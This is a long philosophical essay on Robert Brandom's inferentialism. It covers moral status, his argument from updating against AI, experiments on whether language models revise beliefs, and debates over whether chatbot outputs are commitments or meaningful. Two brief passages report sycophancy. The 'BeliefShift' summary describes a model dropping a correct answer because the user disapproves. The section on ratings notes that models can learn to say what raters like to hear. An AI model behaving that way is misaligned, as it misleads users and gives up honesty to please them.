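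The construction is more convincing as an account of how the first subjects could have arisen. They had no scorekeepers to correct them, so they needed another way to find out that they had gone wrong, and hunger would provide one. A newcomer to an existing community has other people to correct her. To make a living body a condition for newcomers as well, Brandom would need a premise that his argument doesn't contain, for example that nothing can make a mistake of its own unless things can go well or badly for it. Some philosophers of biology would accept that premise.

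Wretzel (2017), in *Normative Pragmatism, Interpretationism, and Discursive Recognition*, argues that Brandom can't explain how anyone learns to use the norms. The difficulty is clear with a baby, whose parents ask her questions and answer on her behalf long before she can hold anyone responsible for anything. Treating her as a future subject seems to be part of how she becomes one, but it isn't yet mutual recognition.

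### Those who can be wronged

A newborn has no commitments, but a nurse who handles him roughly because she is bored still wrongs him, not only his parents. What he has is usually called moral status. *Moral Status*, a philosophical analysis of the notion, defines a being as having moral status if moral agents have obligations, for its own sake, about how they treat it. It bases these obligations on the being's interests. A museum guard mustn't scratch the paintings, but he owes this to the owner and the visitors, because nothing can go well or badly for a painting.

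On this definition, the one who has the obligation, such as a nurse, must be an agent, but the one who benefits from it, such as a baby, needn't be. Brandom's theory is about what it takes to have obligations, so it implies nothing about who can benefit from them. Someone who argued that nobody can wrong babies because babies can't undertake commitments would also have to assume that only those who can undertake commitments can be wronged, which is a bad assumption.

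Still, Brandom's pairing of authority with responsibility makes the baby an awkward case. If the nurse is responsible to the baby, he has a kind of authority over her without being responsible for anything in return. Brandom thinks this position, which Hegel's master also claims, makes no sense. The obvious reply is that the master claims authority as a subject and the baby doesn't. Brandom already allows that the metal in a coin has authority over whether it's correct to call the coin copper, even though the metal takes no part in the practice. Similarly, the baby's pain could determine whether the nurse is treating him correctly. But someone who calls a copper coin nickel doesn't wrong the coin. To explain why the nurse's mistake is worse, Brandom has to add that the baby has interests and that they matter.

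Sentience is the most common basis for this addition. Anything that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, even if it can't say so. *Cognitive Disability and Social Inequality* describes how the philosopher Peter Singer uses this idea to compare people with very severe cognitive disabilities to other animals, since both have an interest in avoiding pain. The comparison offended many people, but it explains why it's wrong to hurt either of them, regardless of whether they can give reasons.

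It would also protect many animals. In *Boundaries of Consideration*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) rejects the view that only mammals, or only vertebrates, have the right kind of brain for sentience. If he is right, a cook who drops a live crab into boiling water may be wronging it, whether or not crabs have concepts.

Some animals may be closer to sapience than Brandom's examples suggest. Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) trained hooded crows to choose a card that matched a sample. They then showed the crows a sample with two identical shapes and two cards, neither of which repeated those shapes. The crows tended to choose the card whose two shapes were the same. Brandom could say that this is only a cleverer kind of sorting, because a crow doesn't treat its choice as ruling out anything else. He may be right, but what we may do to a crow doesn't seem to depend on whether he is.

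Sentience doesn't explain everything people believe about moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, people outside philosophy widely agree, at least in principle, that infants and conscious adults with severe cognitive impairments have the same moral status as other human beings. The encyclopedia's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* gives an example from medical research. Scientists may do harmful experiments on primates if the likely benefit to human health is large enough, but not on a disabled person for the benefit of others, even if she understands no more about the research than a primate would. If sentience were all that mattered, this difference would be hard to defend.

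A theory that bases status on reasoning has more trouble with the same people. Singer himself follows Michael Tooley in holding that only persons, in a demanding sense that excludes infants and most animals, can have an interest in going on living. The best answer available to Brandom about the child in the locked room was that she could *learn* to give and ask for reasons. That answer covers most infants, but not cats or people who will never learn.

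Basing moral status on relationships would not protect the child in the locked room, who has no caring relationship and needs protection more than anyone. A relational view can at least count a parent's care for a child who will never return it, whereas recognition in Brandom's sense has to be mutual, even though the two approaches might seem close. Häyry (2016) compares Eva Kittay's relational view with Jeff McMahan's view, which rests on psychological capacities, in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*. He argues that neither is enough by itself to support what its defender wants to say about infants with severe cognitive disabilities.

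*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that both sentience and cognitive sophistication come in degrees, so a theory of moral status has to say how much is enough and why. The ability to answer for a claim also grows gradually. A community can set a threshold by convention, as it does with the voting age. Conventions suit statuses that the community creates, but they are a poor way to decide whom the community may hurt.

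In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard offers a premise that would connect reasoning with the treatment of animals. She argues that when people pursue what is good for them, they treat it as worth pursuing because it matters to the creature whose good it is. Other animals also have a good that matters to them, so people are committed to taking it into account. Brandom could adopt this argument, since it draws out what people are already committed to. He would still have to defend it, because someone might reply that they pursue their own good simply because it is theirs.

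To infer that a subject has moral status, we also need a further premise. If the parish council is a subject, residents may owe it an honest answer when it asks who damaged the bridge, and a contractor may owe it a refund, because of its place in the practice. But if the county abolishes the council and hands the bridge to someone else, nobody has to grieve for the council or has done to it what the nurse did to the baby.

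## Brandom's argument about artificial intelligence

Brandom's definition of a subject mentions neither a living body nor feelings, so it doesn't rule out machines. But in the third lecture of *Between Saying and Doing* (2008) he gives a separate reason to doubt that anyone could program a computer to talk. It concerns speakers' ability to ignore almost everything they know when they change their minds, an ability they rarely notice they have.

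### Conversation as the test

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether machines can think by having people converse with them. A machine passes if people can't tell it from a human speaker. Brandom (2007) accepts this test in the lecture typescript *Artificial Intelligence and Analytic Pragmatism*. If nobody can tell a machine from other speakers, however long the conversation and whatever the topic, he sees no point in denying that it really talks and therefore thinks.

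This fits his view of the parrot, since a machine that could do everything with "red" that the parrot can't would understand the word. But a typed conversation can't show whether the machine can tell a red cup from a green one. Brandom would probably have to say that the machine, like a blind speaker, can rely on other people to tell them apart.

John Searle has argued that artificial intelligence without sentience makes no sense. Brandom rejected this in a 2018 interview with Frápolli and Wischin (2019), *From Conceptual Content in Big Apes and AI*, and said he saw no reason in principle why computers couldn't be speakers.

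Language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of Turing's test. *Large Language Models and the Turing Test* (Rapaport, 2025) describes the disagreement about what this means. Some conclude that the models show signs of thinking. Others say that they pass without being intelligent, and appeal to Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese notes by following a rule book. Brandom can't call a machine unintelligent if it passes the test as he understands it. But his version is much harder than a few minutes of chat, since a judge with a month could ask how something the machine said in the first week fits with what it is saying now.

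### From symbols to abilities

Searle aimed the Chinese Room at the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking just is handling symbols according to rules. Brandom thinks defenders of this theory have a lot to prove. A computer can simulate a forest fire by handling symbols without burning anything, so they have to explain why it can't also simulate thinking without actually thinking.

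He therefore asks about abilities instead of symbols, and his model is long division. To divide 952 by 7, a pupil finds that 7 goes into 9 once, with 2 left over. She brings down the 5 to make 25, takes away three sevens and has 4 left. Then she brings down the 2 to make 42, which is six sevens, so the answer is 136. She needs to be able to multiply, subtract and follow a list of instructions in which the result of one step can determine which instruction comes next. Brandom calls building an ability from simpler ones in this way *algorithmic elaboration*, and the reverse, taking an ability apart into simpler ones, *algorithmic decomposition*.

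The decomposition of long division is *substantive* because people can multiply and subtract before they can divide. A decomposition that included division itself among the simpler abilities would be easy to give but useless as an explanation. Some abilities may have no substantive decomposition. Brandom's example is wiggling a finger, which people don't do by doing something else.

The question about AI is then whether talking has a substantive decomposition, which would be a set of abilities that an algorithm could combine into the ability to talk, each of which something that can't talk could have. Brandom calls the claim that there is such a set "pragmatic AI". By talking he means using a language that people could speak even if they had no other, which excludes programming languages such as Fortran.

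The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that symbolic AI would fail because nobody could turn all the practical skill that people rely on into explicit rules. This objection doesn't apply to pragmatic AI, which starts with skills. Critics of pragmatic AI instead have to find an ability that every speaker must have and that no algorithm could build out of the skills of non-speakers.

### The argument from updating

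Brandom's candidate is *updating*, which means adjusting one's other commitments when one of them changes. Suppose Nora learns that there are no ferries today. She should stop expecting her mother for lunch, and she might cancel the taxi from the harbour. She needn't reconsider whether her oven works. The argument has five steps:

1. To understand a claim is to know, at least roughly, what difference it makes to a speaker's other commitments and entitlements. So anyone who talks must be able to update.
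2. What difference a claim makes depends on what else the speaker accepts. To update, she must be able to tell which further information would spoil each of her inferences and which wouldn't. Brandom calls the information that an inference can survive its *range of counterfactual robustness*.
3. Language lets speakers define endless new properties, so any news about one thing changes some property of everything else. Speakers must ignore nearly all these changes.
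4. Nobody can ignore what they can't attend to, and only a speaker can attend to most of these properties.
5. So only speakers have the ability to ignore them, and there is no reason to expect that an algorithm could build it from abilities that non-speakers have.

Fodor supplied the best-known example for the third step. He called a particle a "fridgeon" at any moment when his fridge is on, so every particle in the universe becomes a fridgeon when the fridge switches on. Nora's floor then has a new property, but she doesn't check whether it will still bear her weight. Similarly, a death in Utah may give her the same eye colour as the oldest living inhabitant of Provo, but this shouldn't affect her opinion of her glasses.

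She can't put all such properties on a list of things that never matter. If someone reliable told her that her floor consisted of fridgeons, she could conclude that Fodor's electricity was working. Brandom argues that a property is irrelevant only *to* a particular inference, so she has to sort the relevant properties from the irrelevant ones again for each inference.

AI researchers know a version of this difficulty as the *frame problem*. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) traces it to John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who asked how a program could deal efficiently with all the facts that an action leaves unchanged. Dennett illustrated it with robots that have to get a battery out of a room containing a bomb. The bomb goes off while one robot is still proving that moving the battery won't change the colour of the walls.

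Keeping score is comparatively easy. Brandom told Marshall that one version of *The Sims*, a computer game about simulated people, already used the idea of tracking what everyone is committed and entitled to. A game can do this because its designers decide in advance what can be relevant to what.

Brandom says that he has no knock-down argument, and that updating is the best candidate he can think of. The argument is weakest at its fifth step. The fact that only speakers can ignore fridgeons doesn't show that this ability can't be built out of simpler ones. Only people who can do long division can find the remainder in one, yet long division can be built out of multiplication and subtraction. Any ability worth explaining includes things that people without it can't do. In a footnote, Brandom relies on a more modest claim, that we have no idea how to build the ability to sort relevant from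 irrelevant properties out of simpler abilities. That was fair in 2008, but it describes what people knew how to do at the time, and advances in engineering could make it false.

### What a lioness ignores

Schaefer (2011) argues in *A Defence of AI-Functionalism Against Brandom's Arguments from Holism* that animals already solve a problem of the same kind. A lioness can usually get food by pouncing on a young animal, but not if its elephant parents are standing next to it. Almost anything she might notice could upset one of her plans. Yet while stalking a zebra she doesn't consider whether to spin round three times, or whether the pebble by her paw is smaller than the zebra. She could attend to spinning, and would if a circus trainer fed her for it. Schaefer compares her to a person who never thinks about fridgeons until a philosophy exam requires it.

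Brandom can answer that speakers have far more to ignore, since a lioness can't even consider the eye colour of somebody in Utah. This is true, but it matters only if ignoring each thing takes some effort. Schaefer thinks it doesn't, because people's surroundings, training and biology keep them from attending to most things. He thinks philosophers see a special ability here only because they expect people to have a principled reason for everything they ignore.

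Brandom later described the problem similarly, saying in 2018 that reasoners shouldn't worry about what might spoil an inference until someone brings it up. That resembles his rule that speakers are entitled to their claims until somebody properly challenges them. But a good reasoner sometimes thinks of an important point that nobody has brought up, and Schaefer admits he hasn't solved this difficulty either. For example, Nora should remember that her mother has the only key to the shed, even if the person who told her about the ferry never mentioned sheds.

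### Building an ability by training

The argument from updating might seem to imply that nobody could have learned to talk, since it concludes that no algorithm could build talking from the abilities of non-speakers. Yet most babies learn to talk, and at some point our ancestors did too.

Brandom answers that people can get from one ability to another in a second way, which he calls *elaboration by training*. Someone who can draw horses may learn to draw people, although nobody could write out the steps. Whether training will work depends on the learner and the method, and people find out by trying. Brandom credits this idea to the later Wittgenstein, who kept returning to the fact that people who have had the same training mostly go on in the same way.

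Brandom describes training as a loop in which the learner responds to a stimulus, the trainer responds to the learner, and this changes how the learner is disposed to respond next time. Teachers can occasionally turn a whole course of training into a flowchart. According to Brandom, there is a sequence of lessons, tests and exercises that will teach any pupil who can count to add numbers of any length. He has heard that nobody has managed this for subtraction. Such a flowchart is an algorithm, but the teacher follows it, not the pupil, and only experience shows that it works.

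The training of a language model fits this description well. A model is a very large network of simple calculations, and the numbers that determine their results are its *weights*. In the first stage of training, a program gives the network a piece of text, and the network assigns a probability to each possible next word. The program then adjusts the weights to make the word that actually came next more probable. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) describes a model as answering only questions about how a text is likely to continue, even after further training on people's ratings of its answers. No trainer watches the learner in the first stage, but Brandom counts learning without a trainer as an important kind of training.

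Perini-Santos and Barth (2025), in *A Inteligência Artificial como Metavocabulário Pragmático em Robert Brandom*, also compare elaboration by training with machine learning. One difference is that Brandom says nobody can specify in advance what makes training work, whereas engineers can specify every step of a network's training because they wrote the program that carries it out. They can't say in advance everything the trained network will be able to do. In this respect the training is like the flowchart for teaching children to add.

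The comparison causes trouble for Brandom's argument because the trained model is itself an algorithm. Anyone with the weights could in principle work out the model's next word by multiplying, adding and comparing numbers in a fixed order, usually with a random draw at the end. This arithmetic doesn't require the ability to talk, since a pocket calculator can do it. So if the model talks, talking has a substantive algorithmic decomposition, which the engineers found through training. Brandom presents training as an alternative to algorithmic elaboration, but when the learner is a computer program, successful training produces an algorithm.

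### Borrowed abilities

An obvious reply is that the model's ability may only be borrowed from people who could already talk, since its weights come from an enormous amount of text they wrote. Brandom's second condition was supposed to prevent this by requiring that the simpler abilities belong to things that can't talk.

But the condition concerns what the algorithm combines, not where it came from. The person who first wrote down long division could presumably already divide, but a pupil who can't divide can still use the method. Learning from speakers doesn't disqualify a learner either, since children also learn from speakers.

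The reply is a stronger objection to the more ambitious claim that language models show how talk could begin among creatures who had none. The models are trained on human text, and the first speakers had no text to learn from. In the 2018 interview Brandom distinguished the question of whether a computer could join our conversations, using words that we have made meaningful, from the question of whether a group of computers could give meaning to the messages they send each other without our help. He thought the second much more challenging, though he saw no reason in principle why either was impossible. The success of language models bears only on the first question. Evidence about the second would have to come from machines that developed a language without human text.

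Brandom could also object that a list of billions of multiplications explains nothing. He wanted to understand knowing *that* something is so through knowing *how* to do things, and nobody would learn what it takes to make a claim by watching the clerk with the calculator. Perini-Santos and Barth make the related complaint that people most need to state their reasons when circumstances change in a way that no existing rule covers, and that if training is what enables people to handle such cases, nobody can fully specify how. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of language. But Brandom's two conditions require only that the decomposition exists, whether or not anyone finds it illuminating.

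### Can language models update?

In 2018 Brandom said that the biggest technical challenge for AI was *non-monotonic* reasoning, in which new information can spoil a good inference, as the tray of ice spoiled the inference from "The kettle has just boiled" to "The water is hot". He thought nobody could yet build a system that reasoned this way, and said it remained to be seen whether neural networks were suited to it. He was speaking more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, so his remarks don't settle whether later models have this ability.

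Models do well on simple cases. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested inferences such as "Birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", so "Tweety flies". Extra facts, such as that Tweety is a sparrow or that whales swim, shouldn't affect this conclusion, and they mostly didn't change the answers of the leading models of the time. Smaller models got about three quarters of the sparrow cases right. Several of the best models did worse when the prompt included worked examples.

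Models do less well when a distraction sits in the middle of a hard problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) describes an early study by Shi and colleagues, who added irrelevant sentences to school arithmetic problems and found that models made many more mistakes. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave 38 models 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered their accuracy. Models that can't reason step by step lost 2.6 percentage points more than models that do so by default, but the standard error was 3.0 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The result is also too uncertain to rule out that reasoning gives some protection.

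Reasoning may make distractions worse. According to *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026), models trained to reason about images mention irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, and when they answer incorrectly, they have often used such an object as evidence. Irrelevant text can also harm a model's performance without entering its reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed self-contained problems among unrelated material, in one case Shakespeare, and found that models reasoned more briefly about the problems.

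All these tests give the model the irrelevant information, so they test whether it can dismiss something already mentioned, which is only part of Brandom's problem. Models hardly ever bring up fridgeons by themselves. The opposite failure, missing something that nobody mentioned, is closer to what troubled him. *ProRAC* (2025) found this failure in problems about actions, where models sometimes updated some of the objects an action affected but overlooked its indirect effects on others. For instance, a model might register that someone has carried a tray from the dining room into the kitchen, but not that the cups on it have moved too.

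Other experiments change a premise and check what happens to the conclusion. *DeltaLogic* (2026) did this with small models and found that some kept their old answer, some stopped giving a definite answer, and some mostly revised correctly but occasionally changed an answer that should have stayed the same. Models have even more trouble when a premise contradicts what they learned in training. In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025), models were right 60 to 75% of the time when the prompt added new information, but only about half the time, no better than guessing, when it contradicted what they had learned. Extra training on the task raised the first figure to about 90% but barely changed the second.

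*Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that a network saves space by using the same calculations for many similar cases. This helps it to generalise, but also makes it hard to revise one case without changing similar ones.

A model can change its answer without updating anything in Brandom's sense. *BeliefShift* (2026) distinguishes revision, which new evidence causes, from drift, which comes from a model's own bias, such as a tendency to agree with the user. Giving up a correct answer only because the user disapproves is an example of drift.

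*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) comes closest to measuring Brandom's range of counterfactual robustness. The researchers took a claim that a model accepts, such as "Oslo is in Norway", and paired it in turn with every other claim in the same subject area that the model accepts or leaves open. The claim's *stability* is the fraction of these pairings in which the model still accepts it. They determined what a model accepts with a probe, a small program that uses the model's internal activity to classify statements as true, false or neither for that model. Across 12 models, average stability was typically 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

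Most facts about other cities have no bearing on where Oslo is, so a perfect reasoner would presumably score higher than 0.88, although the probe may account for some of the shortfall. The measure does predict behaviour. When Dies and colleagues compared claims that a model accepted equally strongly, its acceptance of the less stable ones usually shifted more when someone kept challenging them in conversation. But Brandom cares about which suppositions should dislodge a claim, and the measure only counts the ones that do. A model that still placed Oslo in Norway on the supposition that it is in Sweden would score higher, even though its inference would be worse.

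Perini-Santos and Barth conclude that neural networks haven't solved the frame problem. They cite image classifiers that learned to recognise elephants by skin texture, and so could miss an elephant in silhouette. They argue that a network that has learned which features matter in its training data can't tell when other features matter, and that developers can only patch such failures case by case.

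This evidence shows that models update unreliably, not that they can't update. Most of the experiments used small or outdated models. Irrelevant passages in exams mislead students too. Brandom also doesn't require perfection. He calls understanding a matter of degree and accepts that speakers' ability to sort what matters from what doesn't is "fallible and incomplete".

The successes of the best models are therefore better evidence than the failures of weaker ones. To fix a bug in a large program, a model has to find the other code that depends on the line it changes, including code nobody mentioned, and leave thousands of other lines alone. Leading models now do this routinely. Since they do it entirely by arithmetic, it has become hard to maintain that no algorithm could build the ability to update from abilities found in things that don't talk. Brandom's remaining option is to say that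 such a model updates a text and not a set of commitments, because nothing it produces is an assertion that anyone could hold it to.

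## Do language models undertake commitments?

Dana asks a chatbot whether she can prune her plum tree in January. It replies that she should wait until summer, because a plum pruned in winter is more likely to catch a fungal disease called silver leaf. When she adds that her neighbour always prunes in January, it replies that the neighbour probably has apple trees, which people do prune in winter. A gardener who wrote these replies would have made a claim and defended it, and Dana could hold him to both. Whether the chatbot has claimed anything depends on whether it can undertake a commitment, and philosophers who accept most of Brandom's theory disagree about that.

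### The argument that they don't

The article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* uses Brandom's theory to argue that large language models don't understand language. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends the article and extends its conclusion to speech acts. The argument has three premises:

1. To assert something is to undertake a commitment.
2. Only someone who responds to norms *as norms* can undertake commitments.
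3. Language models only reproduce statistical regularities, which isn't responding to norms as norms.

It follows that language models don't assert anything.

The first premise is Brandom's. Someone who follows Stalnaker in thinking of an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground could reject it, but that would not settle whether language models undertake commitments.

Responding to a norm as a norm, as the second premise requires, means treating what one does as correct or incorrect, as well as behaving in a way that happens to fit. Unlike a river keeping to its banks, a driver keeping to the left can notice that she has drifted across the line and treat this as a mistake. The premise requires a speaker to have a general ability to treat what she says as right or wrong. It can't require her to notice every norm that binds her, since Brandom thinks people have many commitments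 they haven't noticed. Read this way, the premise is hard to dispute.

In *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence in the Context of Artificial Intelligence?*, Kublikowski (2025) agrees with Brandom that understanding is a practical skill. Someone who understands the word "friend", for example, knows that a friend is honest with you and doesn't act against your interests. But he thinks the fundamental difference between people and AI is that people are aware of their own rational activity. One of his examples is Watson, an IBM program that played the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Contestants had to name two disciples of Jesus whose names end with the same letter and are both among the ten most popular baby names. Watson immediately produced "Matthew and Andrew". A human player gave the same answer, but only after considering James and Judas and realising that few parents call a baby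 Judas.

The illustration is out of date, because models that reason step by step now routinely write out candidates and reject them on grounds like this. Kublikowski can reply that they do it without awareness. By awareness he may mean experience, but Brandom doesn't make experience a condition of understanding. He may instead mean the ability to treat one's own claims as open to correction. The second premise requires that ability, and we still have to find out whether models have it.

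### What the statistics show

The third premise matters most, and Sambrotta supports it with Brandom's criticism of regularism. A model's replies may fit the norms of inference very well, but fitting a norm isn't the same as following it. On this view, the model has learned only which words usually come after which.

The first stage of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next word. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say it is a mistake to infer from this that the model does nothing else, and they call the mistake the redescription fallacy. The training objective shaped the model, but it doesn't fully describe what the trained model does. Similarly, natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors leave descendants, but a person reading a bus timetable isn't just leaving descendants.

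Prediction is also only one of the training objectives. Developers go on to train a model on examples of good conversation and on people's rankings of its answers. Many also reward it when a program confirms that its solution to a mathematical problem is correct, regardless of how common the words in the solution are. Models memorise some passages word for word, but Millière and Buckner point out that they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

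Sambrotta could drop the word "statistical" and say that any training of this kind, however elaborate, produces only regular behaviour. But the premise might then apply to people too. The cells in Dana's brain also behave in regular ways, and a complete physical description of them wouldn't mention commitments. The gerrymandering argument shows that no pattern in behaviour alone determines what anyone ought to do. That applies to Dana's behaviour as well as the chatbot's, so it can't distinguish them.

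Sambrotta's *If God Looked Into AIs* (2023) takes its title from Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have found out whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. The paper concludes that following a rule doesn't consist in having the right internal states, so a rule written into a computer's code wouldn't show that the computer follows it. By the same reasoning, finding only statistics inside a language model wouldn't show that the model doesn't follow rules.

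The later commentary also says that models respond to norms of a kind, "statistical norms governing token co-occurrence", where a token is a word or part of one. This claim is hard to reconcile with the criticism of regularism. If patterns of co-occurrence are mere regularities, they aren't norms, so there is no norm here for a model to respond to. If models do respond to norms of some sort, they have the ability that the second premise requires, and the only remaining question is which norms they respond to.

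Both people and models behave in regular ways. Sambrotta argues that people differ from models partly in how they learn and partly in how others treat them.

### Children, ratings and written constitutions

Suppose a four-year-old says that a bat is a bird, and her aunt tells her that it isn't, because bats feed their young on milk. According to Sambrotta, the aunt is treating her niece as someone who has undertaken a commitment and must answer for it, not just sorting her sentences into good and bad ones. A week later the child may begin to keep score herself, by correcting her little brother or demanding to know why a penguin counts as a bird if it can't fly.

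In training on human feedback, people rank several answers that the model gives to the same prompt. Developers then usually train a second network to predict these rankings, and adjust the model's weights so that its answers get better predicted scores. In the basic method, raters don't give reasons for their rankings. A rater can also put "A bat is a bird" last without thinking that anybody has claimed it, just as an editor can pick the better of two anonymous drafts without wondering who is responsible for the worse one.

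Still, the rater puts the answer at the bottom because it is wrong. She should rank a widespread online myth about bats below a truth that hardly anyone has written down. People's judgements about correctness therefore shape the model directly, and Sambrotta's claim that the norms guiding its learning remain "fundamentally statistical" seems mistaken. The claim also seems to idealise how children learn. When the niece was one, her aunt corrected her by frowning. In Brandom's own account of training, the trainer's response changes what the learner is disposed to do next, and this applies equally to frowns and rankings.

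Raters sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the same rankings may fit both "say what is true" and "say what the rater likes to hear". The niece could likewise learn to say whatever pleases her aunt, but she has more ways to tell what is true, because she can look at a bat, hear two adults disagree about one, and ask questions. The difference seems to be one of degree, since a model can get some of this from the disagreements in its training text, and more if it can look things up or run a program to test its own answer.

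Developers can also train a model on a written constitution, which sets out how the model should behave and why. In one method, the model drafts a reply, criticises it against a principle in the constitution, and rewrites it. Further training then makes replies like the rewritten one more likely. Suppose the constitution says that the model should admit when it is unsure, because people will act on what they read. Unlike a ranking, this reason shows how to apply the principle to new cases. It implies that admitting doubt matters more when the model is advising someone on when to prune a tree than when it is suggesting the second line of a limerick.

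This is closer to what the aunt did when she mentioned milk. But a document can't supply the ability to apply it, for the reason Brandom gives against regulism. The constitution can only direct the model's existing ability to identify which drafts conflict with the principle, and the model acquired that ability from text written by people who had it.

The child can also answer back. If she points out that her aunt called a spider an insect last Sunday, her aunt has to concede. A model can produce an objection to its constitution, and the developers may find it persuasive and change the document, but no established practice obliges them to reply. In this respect the arrangement resembles the old obedience model, in which one side has the authority and the other has the responsibility. Children start out in much the same position, but the adults intend it to be temporary.

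Sambrotta holds that practices of correction help create the norms of a language, and don't merely teach them. This is plausible for a community, because a community in which nobody ever corrected anybody would have no norms. It is less plausible that each speaker must have a history of being corrected. If a woman woke up from an operation speaking fluent Portuguese, people in Lisbon would hold her to her promises without asking how she had learned to make them. She was already a subject in another language, so the example doesn't prove that a newcomer could do without an upbringing. But it suggests that an upbringing matters because of what it enables people to do and the place it gives them among others who will hold them to their word.

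### The case for counting them in

Ryan Simonelli's *Sapience without Sentience* (2026) takes an inferentialist approach to language models and reaches a much more favorable view of them, on which they could understand without feeling anything. An inferentialist can argue that if grasping the word "plum" is knowing how to use it in inferences, and a vast amount of text shows how people do so, then a system might acquire the skill from text. Dana's chatbot gave different advice for plums and apples, and its reason fits only one of them. It has never seen a plum, but on Brandom's account of deference, a blind woman can still call her front door red.

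In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) also starts from Brandom's semantics and criticises accounts that exclude AI systems. On his view, an AI system can inhabit the space of reasons, Sellars's phrase for the domain in which people justify what they say, if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. He argues that the extreme complexity of deep neural networks does not prevent them from being rational agents. Complexity does not seem to be an obstacle for people either, since nobody can trace the nerve cells behind a gardener's advice, and people who doubt the advice ask him for his reasons.

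Marchettoni thinks that this reopens the debate about whether algorithms need to be transparent. This is plausible, since an applicant whose loan is turned down by a bank's system wants to know what justified the refusal, and a map of the network wouldn't show her that. But the reason a system gives may have little to do with what produced its decision. People rationalise too, so this doesn't disqualify a system from the game of giving and asking for reasons, though someone who wants to predict its next decision may still need the map.

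*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) offers a more cautious defence. It examines arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have mental states and finds none of them decisive. It holds that people's ordinary practice of attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires gives some reason to attribute them to models, though further evidence could defeat that reason. The paper limits this claim to mental states understood in metaphysically undemanding terms, and recommends much more caution about consciousness. Brandom's commitments are undemanding in that they aren't hidden inner states, but they require something beliefs don't, because a commitment needs other people.

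Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, uses that last point to argue against the idea that models undertake commitments. He says that undertaking a commitment means having a position in a practice where others can challenge you, sanction you, and leave you to bear the consequences when you lose an entitlement. Having a position isn't a kind of behaviour, so he concludes that no behaviour could prove a model has one, and that making models more capable brings them no closer to it. He applies this to research on whether models can report on their own workings. Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern for a known concept into a model's internal activity and found that the model could sometimes report this, though very unreliably. For Fenoglio, even a perfectly accurate report wouldn't be a commitment, because the model wouldn't have to defend it.

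Fenoglio is right that behaving like a member of a club does not make someone a member. But clubs admit people partly because of how they behave, and Brandom, who accepts a very demanding version of Turing's test, would ultimately let behaviour settle the matter. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems a position. If they could, the present exclusion of these systems depends on how people treat them, and that treatment is already mixed. Dana challenged the chatbot's advice and accepted its defence. Fenoglio would say that only Dana assessed anything. Yet in its second reply the chatbot seems to assess her evidence about the neighbour and find it irrelevant, and the two sides disagree about whether this was really an assessment.

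Brandom's considered view treats commitments as things to keep score with, so a language model can be scored more easily than either side suggests. A chess program can be in check or lose on time without anyone settling whether it understands chess. Similarly, MacFarlane's imaginary scorekeepers could open a page for the chatbot and write "Plums should be pruned in summer" in the red column. But entries in that column are meant to expose players to sanctions for claims they can't support, so an entry under the chatbot's name would have a point only if somebody could impose a sanction for it.

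### Meaning without intentions

Everything so far assumes that the chatbot's sentences mean something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if a speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she believes the animal is there. In fact it is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and takes her to be talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixes what "bat" means here, even though another interpretation is the obvious one for her listeners. They make a similar point about "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing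 her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing either woman's glasses, and only the speaker's intention could settle which is meant. They conclude that if a model produces those sentences without any intention, nothing settles who "she" and "her" refer to.

They then extend the argument to words that don't seem ambiguous. Sounds and marks get their meaning from conventions, but a speaker's intention determines which conventions she is using. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English. They grant that intentions have limits. Sita can't use the sentence to tell Canadians in Toronto about a car, because she has no reason to expect them to understand her.

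An inferentialist would ask what Sita is committed to. She would tell people to keep the cat away and open the window wider, and if someone pulled out the cricket bat, she would admit she was wrong. These connections distinguish the animal from the cricket bat as well as an intention does. Brandom can add that an intention is itself a practical commitment, so on his theory it can't be what gives commitments their content. A model's output may have the same connections, for example if its next sentence recommends thick gloves because bats can carry rabies.

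Hattiangadi and Schoubye could object that the sentence about gloves is one more string of marks, and that adding strings to strings never produces a meaning. This is a fair objection to the view that relations between sentences alone fix meaning. They also reject theories that define meaning purely by the relations among a thinker's concepts. *Meaning without reference in large language models* defends such a theory. It argues that models probably capture important aspects of meaning, because meaning arises from the way internal states relate to one another, and that we can find out whether they do only by examining those states. Millière and Buckner explain that a model represents each word internally by a list of numbers that it adjusts to the context, so "bat" in a passage about caves and "bat" in a passage about cricket get different lists. But Brandom can't just borrow this theory,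 because it concerns how a system's states are in fact related, while his concerns what a speaker ought to accept.

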